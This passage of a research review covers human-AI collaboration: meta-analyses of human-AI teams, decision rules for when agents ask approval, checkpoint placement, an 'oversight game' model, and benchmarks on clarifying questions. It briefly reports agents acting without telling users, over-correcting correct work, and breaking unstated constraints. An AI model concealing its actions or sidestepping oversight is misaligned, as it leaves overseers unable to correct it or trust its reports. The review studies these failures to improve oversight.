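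Independent raters thought the ads made with an agent had better text and slightly worse images. The ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. They found no overall difference in how often people clicked, what a click cost, or how long readers spent on the report.

In Ju and Aral's experiment, human pairs that sent a higher share of social messages tended to produce more ads. When people worked with an agent, a higher share of task messages went with better text and images but had little relation to the number of ads. Ju and Aral randomly assigned partners but not the style of talk, so people who were better at the job may have given clearer instructions. This evidence is too weak to justify training staff to drop small talk.

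### Does a person with an AI beat the better of the two?

Ju and Aral had no group in which a person or an agent worked alone, so their experiment can't show whether the combination beat both. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results. The paper compares these using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

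The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

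This is relevant to approval requests because more than 95% of the systems worked in a similar way, with the AI giving its view and a person making the final decision. This arrangement works best while the person is better at the task than the AI, and agents keep improving.

There are reasons to doubt that the loss is inevitable when people work with machines. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the analysis had any chance to learn. In the typical study, participants completed a single session of 30 trials with no practice and never found out whether they had been right.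 Only ten papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

When participants received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, although the plausible range included zero). When participants received explanations but no answers, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so some other difference between the studies could explain the results. Still, feedback plausibly helps. If Ines approves forty payments and never hears which ones were mistakes, she can't learn when to distrust the agent.

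The newest evidence is less encouraging than the 2022–23 studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that searches for experiments on generative AI, extracts their results and updates the analysis as new papers appear. The 26 October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few researchers test the AI alone. Human checks of the system's work were small, but when a model from a different developer rechecked the numbers from 30 papers, it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size.

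In this analysis, combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task performed better, relative to the better of the two alone, than combinations without such a division. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because tasks that are easy to divide may also differ in other ways. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The result fits the design of Cocoa, in which researchers assign each step to themselves or to the agent.

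These figures undermine the assumption that putting a person in the loop is enough to improve decisions. Approval can still be useful, because the figures describe average performance on a task, and an approver is often there to prevent a rare, serious mistake that barely affects the average.

### Solving a puzzle with and without a shared view

A person and an agent may work poorly together because they misunderstand each other and don't notice. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle that psychologists had used to study common ground between people. A Helper sees a pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 similar-looking pieces and must recreate the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. In half the sessions, the Helper also receives a picture of the Worker's progress with each message.

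Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and four more with the model GPT-4.1, some as Helper and some as Worker. The researchers counted exact matches and words, and tracked how the person and the model each referred to the pieces. Another language model labelled every message as presenting a reference, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding or accepting.

Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles, which matches earlier work on human pairs. In those earlier experiments, people who couldn't see each other's work asked more questions and gave more detail. But without a shared view, the pairs in this experiment used about as many words as they did with one, and made fewer clarifications and repairs. Most of their messages simply accepted what had come before. In one exchange, a human Worker asked "is that right?" and the AI replied that it couldn't see the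 board, then moved on to the next piece.

Corrections didn't always last, either. One person told the AI to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle the AI placed the same piece the wrong way round again, and the person had to repeat the correction. Accuracy didn't improve over successive puzzles in either condition, though the researchers had expected it to.

People did adapt to the machine in one respect. The AI Worker sometimes mentioned its software's code numbers for the pieces, and human Helpers began to write things like "put ID0 on 0,0". A code is precise, but the person must remember which piece it stands for. Similarly, an office agent that refers to "invoice 4471-B" requires Ines to remember which invoice that is.

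Poelitz and colleagues had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and they compared their results with published human experiments instead of running human pairs themselves. They also tested a single model that newer ones have long overtaken, so the level of misunderstanding will differ today. The effect of the shared view is more likely to last, because a shared view gives both parties evidence even if neither asks a good question.

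### Misunderstandings in 250,000 conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for breakdowns in ordinary use across 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, they never read the conversations. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, used a language model to label each one on 17 attributes and gave them only grouped results.

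The researchers first checked each attribute by hand on ten conversations from a public collection, and the model agreed with them 56% of the time. They then rewrote its instructions until agreement on those same conversations reached 100%. The labels still deserve some caution, because this result doesn't show that the model labels new conversations equally well.

By the model's labels, 49.7% of conversations contained *friction*, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. The user alone was the source in 19.4% of these cases, usually by leaving something out, and the AI alone in 38.6%. In the remaining 42%, the user gave an incomplete request and the AI made the problem worse by misreading it. It is therefore often pointless to ask which one was at fault, since a clarifying question at the start could have fixed both problems.

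Users tried actively to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. How they did so seems to matter:

- When they repaired the misunderstanding directly, for instance by correcting the AI or supplying missing material, the friction turned out to be productive in 61.8% of cases.
- When they asked questions to find out where the misunderstanding lay, the figure was 67.1%.
- When they challenged the AI's reasoning, it was 81.5%.

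Rewording the same request was less successful. These are correlations, and people who challenge an AI's reasoning probably know the subject well. Still, they suggest that an interface should help users see what the agent assumed, because users can't correct an assumption they don't know about.

Users had longer conversations when the stakes were higher, averaging 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones such as contracts. But the share who substantially reworked the AI's output fell from 60% for consequential tasks to 52% for the highest stakes, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight weakens where it matters most, though they also describe the same users as scrutinising the output most closely. Both readings are possible, because someone who asks what a clause means may be checking a contract properly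 or may lack the knowledge to change it.

The study left out Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products. In a chat, the user can usually correct a misunderstanding with another message. An agent may already have sent an email by the time the user notices the misunderstanding, so the high rate of successful repair may not apply to agents.

### Eighteen guidelines and what they were tested on

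Few product teams can run experiments like these before every release, so many rely on published guidelines. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and Vorvoreanu, 2019) offers 18, developed after Microsoft's researchers gathered more than 150 design recommendations and found that many were similar. According to Jude's (2020) course summary of the paper, the team grouped 168 candidates into 35 concepts and reduced these to 20 guidelines. It then carried out a modified heuristic evaluation, a method in which evaluators check products against a list of rules.

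Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, an online library for designers, groups its 18 guidelines by when they apply: at first contact, during use, when the system is wrong, and over time. Several are relevant to agents. A system that is unsure what the user wants should ask or limit what it does. Users should be able to correct or dismiss it easily, and the system should tell them what their actions will lead to. No guideline covers passing a task to another person, which is a serious gap for an agent like the joinery's.

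In their main study, Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners test the guidelines against 20 popular AI products. The results showed that the guidelines were relevant across many kinds of product and exposed gaps in existing knowledge. They didn't show that people get more done or make fewer mistakes with a product that follows the guidelines.

Later research came closer to that question but did not answer it. *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, by Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, compared how people perceived products that applied a guideline with how they perceived products that violated it. It sensibly included both AI that performed well and AI that performed poorly, because an apology may matter more when the system keeps failing. But the outcome it measured was still perception. *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*, by Anderson, Li and colleagues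 (2021), broke down data from 1,016 people by cognitive style, such as attitude to risk, because the same design can suit some users better than others. This helps designers decide whom to test, but the study examined users' experiences rather than what people and AI achieve together.

Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, found that practitioners used Google's People + AI Guidebook to solve design problems, teach colleagues, talk to other departments and write their own internal guidance. The practitioners wanted more help with the earlier decision of which problem to use AI for. These findings show that the guidebook is useful to people who build products, but not whether their users then work better with AI.

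In the drone experiment, crews liked the pilot more when they believed it was synthetic, but they took no better photographs. Similarly, a guideline could easily make an agent more pleasant to supervise without helping its overseer catch more errors, so ratings can't settle whether the guideline improves oversight.

### Advice for teams and for agents

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming: State of the Art and Research Needs* (2021, final version 2022), unlike Microsoft's list, is better read as a research agenda than as a checklist. A company can't follow it the way it can follow a rule about easy correction, so there is no simple before-and-after comparison to look for. A committee wrote the report for a wing of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The chair was Mica Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness shape much of this field. Because Cooke and McNeese were also members,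 the report isn't fully independent support for the synthetic pilot experiments.

Advice written with current AI in mind is mostly inferred from observed problems. Shao and colleagues recommend interfaces that help users break up consequential work, supply context gradually and engage critically with the output. They also want AI models to get better at recovering from errors, and interfaces to show reasoning and intermediate steps so that users can catch mistakes early. They based each proposal on their data but didn't build or test any of them.

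The 2026 meta-analysis and Cocoa's comparison with chat lend some support to the advice to divide up the work. Showing intermediate steps looks like a weaker safeguard, because the redesigned activity view in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* hardly improved people's judgement of whether the agent had succeeded.

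## When should an agent stop and ask?

Even after a person and an agent have divided up a task, the agent must decide during its own steps whether to go ahead or ask. Its mistakes go through if it asks too rarely, but asking too often leaves the person little reason to delegate the work. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives designers a way to weigh these risks.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

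In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz responded to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes by combining automated help with direct manipulation. His test case was LookOut, a program that read each email a Microsoft Outlook user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then draft an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

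Horvitz gave every outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. The *expected utility* of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The program should make the choice with the highest expected utility. The utilities in the table are invented, and p is the probability that the user wants an appointment.

| Choice | Utility if the user wants an appointment | Utility if not | Expected utility |
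|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 | p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.8p |

With these numbers, a program that could only act or do nothing should act once p passes about 0.56. If it can also ask, it should do nothing when p is below about 0.22, ask when p is between 0.22 and 0.89, and act when p is higher.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should need more confidence before it acts. It should need less confidence when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. If the user didn't answer its question, it withdrew without acting.

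LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. Similarly, an office agent that was unsure about a payment could save it as a draft. But LookOut's mistakes wasted only a few seconds of its users' time, and Horvitz didn't test whether the program saved them time overall.

### A simple rule for approval requests

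The same reasoning applies to an agent that has already chosen an action. If the action is right with probability p and causes a loss L when it is wrong, acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L.

Asking costs c, mostly in the person's time. If the action is wrong, the person catches the error with probability d. Some errors still get through, so the total expected cost of asking is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Asking is the cheaper choice when:

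(1 − p) × d × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that asking prevents. Suppose the joinery's agent is 98% sure of a payment, a wrong payment would cost the firm £500, and interrupting Ines costs £2. If she catches every error, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 1 × £500 = £10, so the agent should ask. If she catches only 15% of errors, asking prevents 0.02 × 0.15 × £500 = £1.50, which is less than the cost of interrupting her. Asking breaks even at d = 0.2.

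The payment is still unsafe in the second result. The firm expects to lose £10 on each such payment, and asking Ines would raise the total to £10.50. The firm would do better to make errors easier for her to spot, or to limit how much a wrong payment can cost.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more general rule, under which a system should pass a decision to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Because the comparison includes the expert's mistakes, having a person available is not enough to justify a question.

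### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs a value for p, and an agent that is wrongly confident will skip the questions it most needs to ask. The rule also needs a value for d, which varies between people and over the course of a day. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most earlier methods for sharing decisions between a machine and an expert treat the expert's reliability as fixed. Their system adjusts how often it hands over a case based on the expert's recent results. It made better use of the expert than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. An office could use this method only if it found out afterwards which approvals had been mistakes.

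Asking can lower d through approval fatigue. Suppose one more request makes Ines 1 percentage point less likely to catch an error in each of the next twenty payments. If the expected loss per payment is £10 before any check, this adds 20 × 0.01 × £10 = £2 to the cost of asking, doubling it. A designer who considers each request separately will miss this added cost and have the agent ask too often.

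Ines may also refuse a correct payment. If she refuses 1% of them and each refusal leads to a £50 late fee, asking costs another 49p on average. The rule also treats a small, frequent loss as equal to a rare, ruinous one with the same average. A firm that could not survive the ruinous loss should ask more often than the rule implies. The rule also ignores who is affected. Asking takes Ines's time, but a mistake may harm a supplier or customer.

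### Questions that could change the plan

An approval request usually has two answers, but the answer to a clarifying question can lead the agent to a different action. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate what such a question is worth. The agent first finds the expected utility of its best current action. It then finds the best action for each possible answer and averages the expected utilities of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. The *value of information* is the increase from the first figure to this average, and the agent should ask only if it exceeds the utility lost by asking.

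Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that Ines means the oak invoice and a 40% chance that she means the delivery invoice. If paying the wrong one would cost £30 to sort out, acting on the better guess has an expected loss of £12. A question that would settle which one she means is therefore worth £12, well above the £2 it costs. If no answer would change what the agent does, a question is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is. A fixed confidence threshold works poorly because it doesn't account for the stakes or for whether the answer would change the agent's action.

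Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar calculation to cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Its agent satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The users in the cooking tasks were simulated, so the results don't account for real people, who may get irritated or answer carelessly.

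### Placing checks in a long task

In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the person may have to search the agent's work to find it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied where to put checkpoints in such tasks. They began by watching eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, including travel planning and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of them disliked checking only at the end. Being able to take control at any time didn't solve the problem, because most didn't know when to look.

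People usually went through the same cycle:

1. *Confirmation*: they compared the result with what they wanted.
2. *Diagnosis*: if it looked wrong, they went back to the start and looked for the first bad step.
3. *Correction*: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. *Redoing*: they waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a calculation of expected time. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each check takes time C, inspecting one step takes D and redoing one step takes R, the expected time to finish the task is:

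T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [(m − i) × D + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

P is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right. Q(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m, and the sum covers every step where that error could occur. V is the expected time from a verified step to the end of the task if all later checks are in the best places. The formula omits correction time because someone must correct each error whatever the schedule.

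This formula is a *recursion*, which means the time from one point depends on the times from other points. *Dynamic programming* solves it by working backwards from the end of the task and storing the best next checkpoint for each step.

In the paper's five-step example, checking, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. Suppose the person has verified the first three steps, and steps 4 and 5 each have an 85% chance of being right. The calculation starts with the last step. If the person has verified step 4, the expected remaining time, V(4), is 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), because an error at step 5 returns the agent to the same point. Solving this gives V(4) = 1.53.

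From step 3, the two options are:

- **One check after step 5.** The first error is at step 4 with probability 0.15 and at step 5 with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The expected time V(3) is 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53), which gives 2.39 units.
- **A further check after step 4.** The expected time is 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39), or 2.96 units.

The single check is better by 0.57 units on average. The further check adds one unit whenever step 4 is right, which is 85% of the time. It saves one unit of redoing if step 4 is wrong and one unit of diagnosis if the first error is at step 5, but these savings average only 0.15 and 0.13 units. If redoing a step took about five times as long as a check, the further check would be worth making.

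### Testing the schedule on 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked, and each person tried both ways of checking on every task. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the researchers set the schedule using success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step.

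The intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. The effect depended on when the agent made its mistake. Time fell by about 29% for early mistakes and by 2% for those in the middle, but rose by 4.5% for late ones.

These figures probably overstate the saving in ordinary use. All six trials in the comparison contained an error, and participants saw only one error-free trial outside it. At the success rates used to set the schedule, the agent would finish roughly a third of these tasks without error, and intermediate checks on those tasks would only add time.

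The agent's own working time also made up 78% of the total. A person who does something else while the agent works gains less from shortening that time and loses more from each interruption.

The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position. In simulations of the same tasks, the best schedule with randomly placed checks was only slightly slower than the optimised one. A product team could therefore get much of the benefit by roughly estimating how many checks a task needs.

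The calculation rests on four stated assumptions:

- The output is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well and reviews it from the beginning.
- An uncorrected error affects later steps.
- Once a step passes a check, all earlier steps are correct.

The last assumption, that a check never misses an error, sets d to 1. But in the first study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Some had expected the agent to correct itself later. If people miss an error at a checkpoint, the next search starts too late in the task and may never reach that error.

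### What changes as agents become more reliable

The success rates in the study came from 2025 agents, but Zhou and colleagues also calculated how the best schedule of checks for a 16-step image-editing task changes with reliability. When each step has at most a 70% chance of being right, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step. As that chance rises above 80%, the number of checks falls quickly, and at 99% only the check at the end remains. If a few steps are much less reliable than the rest, the checks cluster around those steps.

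A rough calculation shows how the best interval between checks depends on an agent's error rate. Suppose the agent is checked every k steps, each step has a small error rate e, and an error means redoing the whole stretch. If a check takes C units of work and redoing one step takes R, the average extra work per step is about C/k for checking plus e × k × R for redoing. The total is lowest when k is the square root of C/(e × R). If a check takes as much work as redoing one step, the best interval is 5 steps at an error rate of 4% and 50 steps at 0.04%, so making the agent a hundred times more reliable makes the interval ten times longer.

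Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a more exact law of this kind and tested it on the model GPT-6 Astra. It correctly predicted the most efficient interval between checks at every level of checking overhead they tried. But a program ran their checks, and a program doesn't get tired or lose track of a long stretch of work. A person who checks every 50 steps has much more to review each time than one who checks every five.

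A more reliable agent may still need approval, because people may trust it with larger decisions. An agent that is 99.98% sure of a £50,000 payment has the same expected loss, £10, as one that is 98% sure of a £500 payment. The attention problem that Bainbridge described also gets worse as errors become rarer, so the person may become less likely to catch an error (d) as the agent becomes more likely to be right (p).

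### The oversight game

The calculations so far treat the person as a fixed part of the system, but people decide how closely to watch an agent, and the agent's behaviour affects that decision. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a two-player game. At each step, the agent chooses either to *play* (act on its own) or to *ask*, and at the same moment the person chooses either to *trust* the agent or to *oversee* it.

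| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can allow the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's setup, the person can intervene only if the agent asks. They designed it this way to study what would lead an agent to accept oversight when nobody can force it to. By contrast, if an agent's harness blocks payments, the person can stop the agent whether or not it asks.

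The main result is that when an agent switches from asking to playing at some point because it does better that way, the switch doesn't harm the person, provided two conditions hold. First, the game must have a *potential*, a single shared score that changes by exactly as much as a player gains or loses whenever either player changes its own behaviour. Second, the part of the person's welfare outside the shared score must not fall when the agent asks less. Overman and Bayati call this second condition the *ask-burden* assumption.

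If the agent gains by switching to play, the shared score must have risen by the same amount. The person's welfare is the shared score plus the separate part, which has not fallen, so the person is no worse off.

Either condition can fail in an office. The agent and Ines have no shared score if a vendor trains the agent to complete as many payments as possible, because the agent then gains from playing even when its mistakes harm Ines. The ask-burden assumption fails if Ines benefits from being asked in a way the score doesn't include. For example, regular questions might help her stay good at recognising fraudulent invoices.

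The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. The result then holds by definition, but it is hard to write a reward that includes everything the person cares about. Small omissions can add up. If the agent's and the person's rewards each differ from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to the next step relative to the current one. With γ at 0.99, this limit is 400 times the maximum difference per step.

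Overman and Bayati tested the game with a shared reward that penalised asking, overseeing and unsafe actions. In the larger test, both the agent and the "human" were language models, which learned from 114 scenarios and were tested on 30 new ones. One scenario involved giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and only 3.9% of the safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw it at almost the same rates. The designers had decided in advance which points were risky, and asking combined with oversight always prevented the harm. The test shows that two models can learn to coordinate under these rewards, but not that a busy person would learn to coordinate with an agent in the same way.

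### Actions that nobody can undo

All these calculations change when an action is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes, which help estimate L.

| Class | Example | Loss if the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent: changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | Wasted time |
| Reversible: has an exact inverse | Creating a file | The cost of undoing it, if someone notices in time |
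| Compensable: someone can make up for it | A booking with a cancellation fee | The fee, plus any effects that remain |
| Irreversible | A settled payment | The full loss |

The class depends on the tools, so a more capable agent is no better at recalling a settled payment. But a firm can often change the tools, as the joinery does by queuing its payments. Suppose cancelling a queued payment costs £1. If someone notices a wrong payment in time 90% of the time, the average loss from a mistake falls from £500 to about £51. An agent that is 98% sure has an expected loss of about £1, which is less than the £2 cost of a question, so it should queue the payment and report it without asking. If people notice only half of the mistakes in time, the expected loss rises to about £5, and a question that catches every error is worth asking.

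Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when users could correct their agent's answers afterwards, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections. But users can correct only what the agent reveals. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests with reversible actions in which some agents acted more often than when the action was irreversible. In one condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. If an agent doesn't report what it did, the chance to undo it may pass before anyone knows.

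*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later, so L should include the effects on the rest of the task as well as the immediate damage. For instance, a fraudulent payment might leave the joinery unable to pay its real supplier.

In Zhou and colleagues' calculation, the agent can always redo a step. If a step is irreversible, the formula needs an extra term for permanent harm. Suppose step 5 in their example sends an order that nobody can cancel, and an error at step 4 would make that order wrong. The further check after step 4 would prevent the harm in 15% of cases. This check adds 0.57 units of time, so it is worthwhile if the harm exceeds about 3.8 units (0.57 ÷ 0.15). A check after step 5 would come too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might require a check before high-stakes actions, regardless of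 the agent's estimated accuracy.

Waiting can be worthwhile even when nobody has anything to ask. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that putting off an irreversible choice has a value of its own, which they called *quasi-option value*, because new information may arrive. A one-off comparison between acting and asking ignores this. When Ines approved the £1,840 payment at 11.20, neither she nor the agent could have known about the split boards. Paying before four o'clock would have gained the firm nothing, so if there was even a 2% chance of such news by then, and the firm could not have recovered the money, waiting was worth about £37.

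Sometimes the agent should also check an irreversible instruction from the user. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. In one test, the harness blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence of a real problem or the user confirmed a second time, which reduced over-correction by about 72%. The second confirmation takes little effort and gives the user a chance to notice that the original work was right.

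Irreversible actions are hardest to handle in the oversight game, because its players learn by trial and error. In a simpler test, Overman and Bayati's agent had to cross a grid with lava on its usual route. Early in training, about 15% of its moves were unsafe, and it took up to 2,500 rounds of practice to bring that to zero. An agent that manages the joinery's bank account would have to practise in a simulation, because mistakes with real money may be impossible to undo.

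## Do present agents ask at the right moments and in the right way?

A rule for deciding whether a question is worth asking only helps an agent that has noticed there is something to ask. Suppose Ines types "Order the oak for the Carrow staircase." The drawing gives the treads as 32 mm thick, but the customer's signed quote gives 27 mm. An agent that opens only the drawing will not notice the conflict. One that opens both may still ask something useless, such as "Are the details correct?" And one that asks about the thickness and is told 27 mm may still copy 32 mm from the drawing an hour later. Noticing the problem, choosing the question and using the answer are separate abilities.

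### Tasks with pieces missing

Researchers test these abilities by taking tasks that agents can already do and removing something needed to complete them. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted 1,131 *blockers* in 300 programming and database tasks: missing facts, ambiguous requests and contradictions that an agent couldn't resolve by searching or guessing. The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied the missing fact only when asked about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

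The scoring measures separately how well an agent notices blockers and how well it chooses its questions. *Recall* is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolved, and *precision* is the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision. The combined score, *Ask-F1*, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either is low, and in this example it would be 14.5%.

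In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, and 39% when it had to ask for missing information. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. More than half of its questions were relevant, but they resolved only 14% of the blockers, so its main weakness was failing to notice that it needed to ask. Both models did worse on the programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 9% and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 2% when they had to ask.

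Agents usually have to explore a task before they notice its blockers. Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the blockers in the database tasks when it had only the written description, and 61% when it could also look through the database and the business rules. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most of the blockers.

Newer models do far better. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' live ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, with GPT-5.3-Codex last at 4.3. The ranking doesn't label this score, but it is almost certainly the percentage of tasks solved, because nearly every figure matches a whole number of the 300 tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 24 in the original results and now scores 38, so changes in the test conditions may account for part of the rise.

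Agents that are good at coding aren't necessarily good at asking for what an incomplete request leaves out. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of programming tasks on which Scale Labs also ranks agents, but only 57% of HiL-Bench. The tasks and harnesses differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much missing information lowers an agent's score.

### The same model in a different harness

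Nearly all the agents on that ranking run in the same research harness, with instructions to ask a knowledgeable person when they are stuck. Commercial products may encourage questions less. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several coding products. With default settings, GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3% in Claude Code, compared with about 40% and 42% on the ranking. Both products include a tool for asking the user, but the agents seldom used it, in some cases because the harness discouraged or prevented questions once implementation had begun.

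The researchers then added their own question tool and rewrote the instructions. Codex rose to 53%, largely in response to strongly worded orders to ask. Claude Code reached only 15%, and it responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. A firm can't predict how often an agent will ask from the model's ranking or from another product's prompt, so it has to test the product it plans to use with its own instructions.

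### Agents rarely ask about limits

The kind of information that is missing also matters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Context here means things like which files or sources to use, and constraints are rules about what the agent may access or change. The 20,160 runs included these results for missing information:

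| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that lacks the goal usually fails to finish, which the user can see, but one that lacks the constraints finishes as often as ever and breaks a rule on the way, which the user may not notice. The zero is partly due to the test's design, since an agent that hasn't been told a rule can obey it only by luck or by asking.

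The agents rarely asked, though, and nobody answered when they did. Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints. All the extra successes come from runs with a question, so the agents must have asked in only about 4% of the missing-constraint runs (3.2 ÷ 76.5), if the tasks on which they asked were of average difficulty. Ines can't rely on questions to remind her of a limit she forgot to mention. It would be safer to write down any limit that matters, and better still to have the harness enforce it.

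### Using the answer

An answer helps only if the agent understands it and can do the rest of the work. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared agents built on late-2025 models, with and without a question tool, on 285 incomplete tasks. On tasks that mainly involved choosing the right tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 42% to 74%. On tasks set in a simulated software company, it asked in 87% of attempts, but its success rate rose only from 34% to 40%.

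The company tasks were harder, and GPT-5.2 had solved only 62% of the complete versions, so task difficulty probably explains much of the shortfall. Misunderstanding also seems to have contributed. A language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that GPT-5.2 had misinterpreted a reply in 30% of the attempts in which it asked a question.

### Why confidence is a poor early warning

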